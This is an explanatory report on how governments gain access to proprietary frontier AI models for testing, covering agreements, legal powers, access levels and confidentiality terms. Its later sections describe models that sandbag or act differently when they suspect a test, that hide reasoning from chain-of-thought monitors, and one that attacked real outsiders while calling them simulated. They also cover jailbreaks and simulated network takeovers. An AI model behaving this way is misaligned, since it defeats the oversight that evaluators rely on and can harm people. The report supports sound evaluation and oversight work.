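# Government access to proprietary AI models for evaluation: agreements, legal compulsion and espionage

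## What government access to an AI model means

A few private companies own the most capable AI models. They keep the models on their own computers and sell access to them over the internet. Governments want to test these models before the public can use them, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. The United States, Britain and the European Union all have public bodies that test models. A government may get access to a proprietary model by agreement with its owner, by legal order, or by spying.

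### The model and its secrets

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A model is proprietary when a company owns it and keeps its essential parts private, above all the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer cannot see what that copy does. Customers therefore get API access instead of the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface, which returns the answers. These requests are subject to safeguards, which are the training, filters and account rules that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

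Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Developers watch for this, and a government tester who sends tens of thousands of questions can look much like a rival in the server traffic.

Trade secret law gives developers some protection. It covers valuable business information for as long as the owner keeps it secret, and weights, training methods and internal test results can all qualify. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no fixed term, but the owner can lose it quickly by being careless about who sees the information. A company that shows a model to officials therefore has a reason to insist on written conditions, even if it trusts them completely. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the US executive order on early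 access to models, attaches requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property to the government's access.

Governments need access to proprietary models partly because nobody, including the developer's own engineers, can tell what a model can do by reading its weights. They have to run it and see what it does. Outsiders can do some of this once a model is on sale, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as sources a regulator can then draw on. None of these sources exist for a model that only the company's staff use. Such a model may also differ from anything the company sells. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and an internal model may have permission to read private code or launch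 training runs. Kwon and Casper call the resulting problem circular, because a regulator needs information to know where to look but can get that information only through oversight.

Like a model that a company uses in-house, a model awaiting release is closed to the public until it comes out. Testing an earlier public model gives officials some guide to the new one, but it cannot show them a jump in ability, which is what they test a new model to find.

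### Evaluation, disclosure, use and approval

A government has access for evaluation when its staff, or testers it has chosen, can give a model their own tasks and record what it does, to measure its capabilities and probe its safeguards. Doing this before the model's release is called pre-deployment evaluation. The access level is how much of the model the testers get, how much information they get about it, and how long they have access.

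Reading a company's documents is disclosure rather than access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of the models they run internally. A regulator with such a report would at least know that a model exists, which is a gain given the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe. But the developer chooses and runs the tests, so the regulator cannot tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a weak test. The disclosure laws of California and New York leave regulators in this position. On Kwon and Casper's reading, both laws require confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data, and neither has a mechanism for independent verification.

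Using a model for government work is a different kind of access. In May 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These agreements make the department a customer. An officer who uses a model to summarise reports learns how well it does that task, but finding out what a determined attacker could get out of the model requires deliberate testing.

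Official language does not clearly distinguish between kinds of access. The June 2026 order in the Federal Register concerns "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. One section uses "access" for rural hospitals and community banks, which are meant to use the models to defend themselves. The next uses the same word for the federal government's access before release, but leaves later terms to define what officials may do with the models during that period.

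Approval is the power to block a release. It is separate from testing, and a body can have either role without the other. The June order provides for early access but states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. If developers still came to need official approval in practice, without a law requiring it, this would be de facto licensing.

### Who does the testing

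The US Commerce Department's testing centre has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This report uses CAISI for all three periods. In the Commerce Department's announcement, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". After an executive order of September 2026 told agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still not following the order.

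The center's work has changed less than its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on models that were still unreleased.

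The centre does this on $10 million a year and without a permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could mute the centre's findings, while others expect it to bring prominence and perhaps money. NIST's list of the centre's output includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on August 14, 2026, and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027, so the report overstates when it says the centre no longer publishes its research. But neither item reports on an American company's unreleased model.

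The National Security Agency (NSA) is the only testing body described here whose main work is covert intelligence gathering. It intercepts foreign communications for the United States and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under the June 2026 order, its director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as covered frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the NSA's AI Security Center as a channel for joint work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The NSA and CAISI both belong to the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which by May 2026 drew on more than ten agencies. Roughly, CAISI does the unclassified testing and the NSA does the classified testing.

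Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, and more than 100 technical staff. By December 2025 it had tested over 30 advanced models. It is not a regulator, and it sees unreleased models because developers choose to show them.

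The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the legal power to obtain access to models for evaluation, request documents, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It is unclear whether the office has enough staff to use these powers. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that it has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

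### Three routes

The ways in which these bodies could reach a model differ on two points: whether the developer knows, and whether it may refuse.

When a government gets access by agreement, the developer knows about it and can legally refuse. When access is compelled, the developer also knows, but a law or lawful order requires it to open the model. Covert access happens without the developer's knowledge or consent. A company can still turn away the EU AI Office in practice and accept the consequences. Even refusing a request for information can bring a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

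Access could be classified in other ways, such as by depth, but much else depends on whether the developer knows about the test and whether it may refuse. A developer that knows about a test can help with it. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, which ordinary customers don't get. The developer can also choose to show a version that makes the model look good. A developer that may refuse can negotiate how long the test lasts, what the testers see and what they publish, while one under a legal order has to argue about what the law allows. Three real cases are harder to classify this way.

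An agency that buys an ordinary subscription to test a model has access by agreement as long as it keeps to the standard terms. The developer may not know that the customer is a government laboratory, but it knows it has a customer and can close the account. If the agency gives a false name to get around a ban on certain users, or collects answers for distillation in breach of the contract, the access becomes covert because the developer's consent no longer covers what the agency is doing. The purchase alone therefore doesn't determine whether access is by agreement or covert.

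A subscription is also a poor way to evaluate a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commercial product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and that request limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. The more basic problem is that a subscription gives access only after the model has been released.

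An agency can also download a foreign model whose weights are public. CAISI has tested such models several times. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and later it assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. By publishing the weights, the developer consented in advance to anyone having them, including foreign governments, so downloading them is not covert access, even though the developer may not know who has them and cannot recall them. The three routes of agreement, legal compulsion and espionage apply only to what a developer has withheld. The agency can study the public model as closely as it likes without the company watching, but it learns nothing about any model the company is now training, and would need one of the three routes to access that.

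Access is harder to classify when a developer agrees because it fears reprisal. The German technology site heise online, in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, applied the word "voluntold" to developers under the June 2026 order. Defining "may refuse" as "may refuse without consequences" would make that word accurate and such access compelled, but it would also leave almost no access in the category of agreement. Governments regulate AI companies, buy from them and decide what they may export, so hardly any company can refuse a government without consequences.

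It seems better to classify access by legal right and to treat pressure as a further fact about the agreement. The legal right determines what a developer can do next. An official who compels access must cite a law, and the developer can ask a court whether that law authorizes the demand. A developer that signs an agreement out of fear has no order to challenge in court, so in that respect it may be worse off than one under open compulsion. The pressure therefore deserves close scrutiny, even though it is not legal compulsion.

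The pressure on a developer depends on what officials could do if it declines, and on whether they have ever done it for that reason. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect industry compliance. It does not describe the suspension as punishment for withholding a model from testers, so the episode shows only that officials could retaliate against a developer that declines. The voluntary framework's rules might have shown what happens after a refusal. The White House finalized them in August 2026 but had not released them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

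## Levels of access and what each lets an evaluator conclude

Suppose a government laboratory asks a new model to break into a practice computer network, and the model fails. A filter may have blocked the request, training may have taught the model to refuse, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or the model may lack the ability. The model itself is harmless in this respect only if it lacks the ability. The testers' level of access largely determines which of the other explanations they can rule out.

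### Testing through the API

An evaluator with ordinary API access works under the same safeguards as any customer, so the test measures the protection that an attacker with a subscription would face. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* includes an example. UK AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. If testers extract harmful output this way, they prove that the model can produce it, but if they extract none, they know only that the safeguards held for as long as they kept trying.

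A developer can remove this obstacle by supplying a helpful-only version and switching off the classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. Testers can then run the same tasks with and without safeguards. Suppose the model completes 12 of 40 tasks without safeguards and 1 of 40 with them. The safeguards are blocking 11 tasks that the model can do, and a new jailbreak could let an attacker complete them. If the model completes 1 of 40 both times, the safeguards had almost nothing to block, so the test doesn't show how strong they are. A developer that publishes only the result with safeguards on would report 1 of 40 in both cases. Government testers have sometimes had much more information than this. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores and known weaknesses.

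Even with the safeguards off, a model that fails a test may still be capable of the task. Testers see answers only to the questions they think to ask, and rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 0.05.

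Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator who can read the raw chain of thought may find that the model had a workable plan for entering the practice network and dropped it, or that it misread the task. The final answer would look the same in either case.

However, a model's chain of thought is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer, and it is becoming less complete. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this trend in models that the institute tested before release. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were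 also better at omitting things from their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the researchers had explicitly asked for the omissions, the result does not show how often models do this in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had anticipated. An evaluator can still treat an incriminating passage as good evidence of a problem, but the absence of such passages is now weaker evidence that there is none.

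### Retraining, internals and weights

Testers who are allowed to fine-tune the model can train it further on their own examples. This can undo the refusals that developers trained into it and bring out abilities that questions alone had not revealed. If the model can break into the practice network after a little fine-tuning, it probably had the ability all along. If it still fails after a serious attempt at fine-tuning, it most likely lacks the ability. Success after fine-tuning on a large set of examples is harder to interpret, because the examples may have taught the model something new. Testers still learn what a well-equipped thief could train the model to do, which a government worried about theft may want to know anyway.

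Charnock and colleagues call this middle level grey-box access. It can also include log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. Testers can use them to calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer directly, instead of making 30,000 attempts to see whether it appears. The calculation covers only the exact wording they specify, and most dangerous answers can be worded in many ways. Log-probabilities can also reveal details of the model's size and design, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

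White-box access lets testers read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it handles a request, and alter them to see how the output changes. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods can uncover dangerous abilities that questions alone miss. But the evidence comes from models with public weights. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model, so the benefit for the models that governments most want to test was a plausible extrapolation.

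None of this requires the developer to hand over the weights, which can stay on its servers while testers work through a special interface or on the company's premises. A government that holds the weights can test without showing the developer its questions, and it can repeat a test a year later on an identical copy. But it has to supply the computing power and guard a second copy against theft. It also won't know from the weights alone what went into the training, or whether customers will get the same version.

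### What the developer's own records add

Some explanations of a test result are easiest to check in the developer's records. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation, may contain a line that causes the model to fail. A list of topics removed from the training data suggests where the model should be weak. Transcripts of the company's internal tests show whether a low score came from a flawed test. Testers can confirm these records only if they have enough access to run their own tests.

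Access to unpublished records can change what an evaluator concludes. In August 2026 Anthropic produced a public report on the risks from its models and a fuller internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, was based on the internal version alone. It examined the claim that misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

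The unpublished examples changed the reviewers' view of the safeguards but not the overall rating. This matters for the next model because a low rating may carry over to a more capable successor if it depends on good monitoring, but not if it depends on limited capability.

Anthropic gave METR more information for its next review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, in this case for the models of July 15, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This disagreement was sharper than in the earlier review, but the two reviews cover different risks, so we can't conclude from comparing them that the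 extra data was the cause.

Outsiders have to take some of this on trust. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. METR partly addresses the problem by stating whether redactions hid anything important to its conclusions, as it did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

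### Three access levels and 20 business days

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels, which they match to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) adds | AL3 (white-box) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions through an API; versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; raw reasoning text; classifiers on or off | Retraining on the testers' own data; control over how the model picks its words; log-probabilities; classifiers' responses | Activations and gradients (which show how changes inside the model affect its output); free choice of training objective; full access to classifiers |
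| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt; tools; the developer's statements about its internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | Settings for tools and for running the model; detailed description of internal test methods | Detailed breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

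Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 where a release decision depends on the results. Under this scheme, a government that tests only the most capable new models should rarely settle for AL1. The levels differ less clearly in the time they give evaluators than in other respects. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators as having too little time at AL1 to rerun tests or design new ones, and enough at AL2, yet they set the same minimum time for both levels.

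The paper does not quantify the security risk of any access level. It describes AL2 as unlikely to pose significant security risks and white-box access as the riskiest, because it gives an evaluator the best chance of reconstructing parts of the model. An evaluator could leak what it learned, misuse a helpful-only version, or carry know-how from one company to a competitor. Supervising the visit also takes staff time. The paper proposes safeguards used in other industries: confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, logs of every file a tester opens, and rooms where documents can be read but not removed. It infers that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks from how often companies volunteer for outside assessments. This is weak evidence for AL3, since companies that volunteer choose how much to show.

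The Code's 20 business days barely fit within 30 days, the longest window that the US framework of June 2026 provides. Any 30 consecutive days include 20 to 22 weekdays, and public holidays can reduce the number of business days further. A window that opened on November 2, 2026 and closed on December 1 had 22 weekdays, but Veterans Day and Thanksgiving left American officials with 20 business days.

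A late start cuts testing time by a larger share than it cuts the access window, because setup and analysis still take the same number of days. If a team needs five working days to connect its tests and check that they run, and five more to analyse and write up the results, a 20-day window leaves ten days for testing. Starting a week late leaves only five, so losing a quarter of the window halves the testing time. Starting two weeks late leaves none, unless the team skips its checks.

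When time is short, evaluators first drop the slowest work, such as retraining the model and building tests specifically for it. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually apply existing tests and catch obvious problems, but lack the time to design new tests or repeat those that failed. Evaluators have often had even less time, and those outside Anthropic who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, since log-probabilities give a reliable estimate from fewer attempts, but extra documents help only if the team has time to read them.

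### Testing without either side revealing its secrets

The developer wants to protect its weights, and the evaluator wants to protect its test questions. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, and a government's questions may be classified because they describe real weapons or weaknesses. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, argue that current arrangements fail to protect both sides at once and neglect the evaluator in particular. With API access, every question passes through the developer's servers. If the developer handed over the weights instead, the evaluator could keep its questions private, but the developer's weights would be exposed.

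A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner, lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. The two sides first agree on a test program and on what may leave the enclave, for instance one score per task. The chip issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running, which both sides check. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions, and only the agreed results come out. Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, but not each other. This suits a fixed list of questions better than an investigation in which each answer prompts the next question.

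Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of special hardware. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, runs the evaluator's questions, and supplies a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the answers. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights. In this basic form the developer still sees the questions, so the method protects the weights but not the questions. If the developer also had to prove that its public service ran the model with the same fingerprint, it could not secretly offer the public a different model from the one evaluated.

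Neither method is ready for routine use on frontier models. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked on enclaves for AI evaluation in 2024, but Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still had to be online at the same time. They expect that such privacy tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

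### Limits at every level

Testers try to get the best performance out of a model, which is called elicitation, but they never know when they have reached it. A model that fails with one set of tools can succeed with another, with no change to its weights, and someone may build the better tools only after the release. Testers can therefore report what the model did and how hard they tried, but any claim that it cannot do more is a judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic problem, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and good scores may show only that training taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. If she is right, even an auditor with complete access would have little firm evidence to verify.

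The version testers examine may also differ from the one customers get, because developers can keep changing a model until its release. Early access means testing an unfinished model, but waiting for the finished one leaves little time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. A government following this approach would record the exact version and settings it tested, and repeat at least the decisive tests on the final model.

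A developer could also deliberately give evaluators a weaker version. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest. Once the public has the model, testers can rerun their tasks on it, and if it does clearly better than the version they tested, the company would need to explain the difference.

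A model may behave differently when its reasoning treats the situation as a test. It may follow rules that it would break elsewhere, or underperform on tasks that would alarm the testers, which researchers call sandbagging. In one pre-release test by UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 96 percent of cases. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told of a monitor. A model can raise the possibility of a test and still act as it otherwise would, but a rate of 96 percent makes this hard to check. Only 20 of 500 runs would be left for comparison, and those 20 may be unusual in other ways.

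White-box access brings an evaluator closer to measuring how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic examined model internals and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of which way those choices changed, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

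Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting a simulation. They replayed in simulation a UK AISI test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, had tried to attack real outsiders. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because suspicion of a test may have caused it. Testers could investigate this by suppressing the internal signs of test awareness and rerunning the same tasks, but they would need white-box access.

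## Access by agreement in the United States and Britain

CAISI and UK AISI have no power to order a developer to give them access to a model, so what they can test, and for how long, depends on what each company has agreed to. In the United States, these agreements began as memoranda of understanding.

### Memoranda, contracts and joint research

A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what two parties intend to do. A contract is an exchange of promises that a court will enforce, usually by making whoever breaks a promise pay damages. Judges look at the wording rather than the title, so a memorandum can contain binding clauses, and its confidentiality clause is often binding. But most of a typical memorandum only states intentions. The Department of Energy (2024) has published its memorandum with the Commerce Department on AI, in which the two departments "intend to collaborate"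 through visits, exchanges of information and planning for possible joint research. Neither party is an AI developer, but the wording is typical.

Suppose a developer states in a signed memorandum that it intends to show government testers its major new models before release, then releases one without telling them. The government can complain to the company or to the press, but it probably can't get damages or a court order stopping the release. The government's commitments are no more binding. If testers planned to finish in three weeks but need five, the developer can release the model without waiting for them.

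A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, gives both sides firmer rights. Under section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property to joint research with a company, but may not pay the company. The company may also contribute money. The statute distinguishes these agreements from procurement contracts. It also allows the parties to agree in advance on who may use any inventions, and forbids the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets obtained from the company.

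Section 3710a also covers information that the joint research produces. The laboratory may keep that information from the public for up to five years if it would have been a trade secret had the company supplied it. A report on how to get past a model's filters might well qualify, so the government could lawfully withhold its own findings about a model's weaknesses.

NIST already requires CRADAs from the members it selects for its AI consortium, a research group that drew more than 600 letters of interest when it was set up. NIST kept the requirement after it renamed and widened the consortium.

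NIST uses a data transfer agreement for another programme, in which developers submit dialogue systems for testing. In the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, NIST promises not to use the programme for oversight or certification. Developers that sign the agreement need not worry that a regulator will use a poor score against them, but this also means that a poor score has no official consequences. CAISI may have made a similar promise to frontier developers, but its announcements do not mention one.

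### What a government promises in return

No statute lists what a government must promise a developer before testing its model under a memorandum. Developers have some protection even without a promise, because the US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An employee who does so can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

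A written promise of confidentiality adds protection against requests under the US Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether information qualifies without that assurance, so a careful company will get it in writing. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and information supplied in confidence, but the trade secrets exemption does not apply if the public interest favours disclosure.

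A useful confidentiality clause would also specify who may see the model's answers, where testers store them and when they delete them. It has to cover every agency and contractor that takes part, and it should require the developer to keep the government's test questions secret and out of its training data.

Intellectual property terms are harder to write, because a test can produce something that both sides want. If a government tester finds a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer wants to hear about it first and keep it from competitors, while the government wants to try it on those competitors' models. One solution is for the government to keep the general method and the developer to keep everything specific to its own system. The developer would also want a ban on distillation.

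The main question about publication is whether the developer may only remove secrets from a report or may also veto its conclusions. A developer has good reason to ask for time to check a draft for trade secrets and for weaknesses it has not yet fixed. But if it can also block findings because they are embarrassing, the public will see only the evaluations that went well.

NIST's announcements of its agreements give the companies' names, the general purpose of the testing and the fact that it can happen before release. They omit how many days' notice a developer must give, which versions it must supply, who owns the results, what rules govern publication and how to end an agreement. An outsider therefore can't tell whether CAISI could publish a damning report over a company's objection.

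### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for the institute to get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

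NIST presented the memoranda as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order in 2025, but the arrangements with the two companies were able to continue because they rested on the companies' consent. NIST reported in May 2026 that the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not publish the new terms, but the announcements differ in emphasis. The 2024 announcement is mainly about safety research, while the later one is about national security and includes "the state of international AI competition" among the things the agreements should help the government understand.

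The same announcement added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for testing before release, assessment afterwards and other research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. NIST calls them "agreements" without giving their legal form, so they may be memoranda like those of 2024 or something more binding.

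CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first memoranda, which is a fast pace for a small office. The count shows that developers do hand over models, but it doesn't measure how deep the tests went. NIST says developers "frequently" reduce or remove the safeguards, which suggests that in some tests they don't.

The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, where testers can use questions that are too sensitive for a company's ordinary servers. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. They bring knowledge that CAISI's own staff may lack, but including them means that more people learn the developer's secrets. A developer may also find it hard to check what happens to information inside a classified system.

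### Britain's access since Bletchley

Britain's access goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where political leaders and the heads of the main AI companies discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what they agreed, records that participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together on tests before and after deployment. This is weaker than a promise by the companies to open their models, which is how the statement is often remembered. No company promised to supply a particular model by a particular date, and the statement provides no penalty for not taking part.

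The statement gave priority to the developer's home government, and most of the companies present were American. It gave governments a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". Governments planned to share results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely, and those countries remained responsible for protecting their own citizens.

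Britain launched its institute at the summit and tasked it with preparing for the next generation of models. In spring 2026, for example, the institute used its access to test whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, could carry out cyberattacks.

In part of the evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute used "capture the flag" tasks, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It averaged five runs for each model and allowed up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

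Such tasks test skills in isolation, so the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with about 16 for an earlier Claude model. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

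The institute then tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement may be real, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded in total, chance alone would give the later version a lead this large almost one time in five.

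Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute as noting that the model had been "explicitly directed and given network access", and that the networks were vulnerable. The results are therefore strong evidence of what the model could do for an attacker who directed it and gave it access to a vulnerable network, but much weaker evidence about well-defended networks. They also don't show whether the model would attack anyone without instructions.

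Anthropic had already decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, so this evaluation was not the reason for the restriction. It was offering the model to selected organisations and, after talks with the White House, to the federal government. The British results made it harder to dismiss the decision as publicity, as some people did, because they came from a body with no commercial interest in the model.

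### Why the home government matters

A developer's staff, servers and bank accounts are mostly in its home country, as are the officials with the most power to help or harm it. For the leading models, that country is usually the United States. The US government can also restrict exports, and under its rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if it happens inside the United States. Britain can offer a developer expertise and goodwill, but it cannot exempt the company from American law. UK AISI's access therefore requires the developer's consent and at least the tolerance of the US government.

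By the summer of 2026 the US government had become much less passive. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September the administration turned to Britain's testers.

Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge first reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to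 Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

The senior official told Politico, "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy". The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. This is a reasonable aim if a new model can find unfixed weaknesses, since anyone else with early access could find them too. It is less convincing as a reason to keep the model from a close ally's testing institute, which might spot a weakness the Americans had missed.

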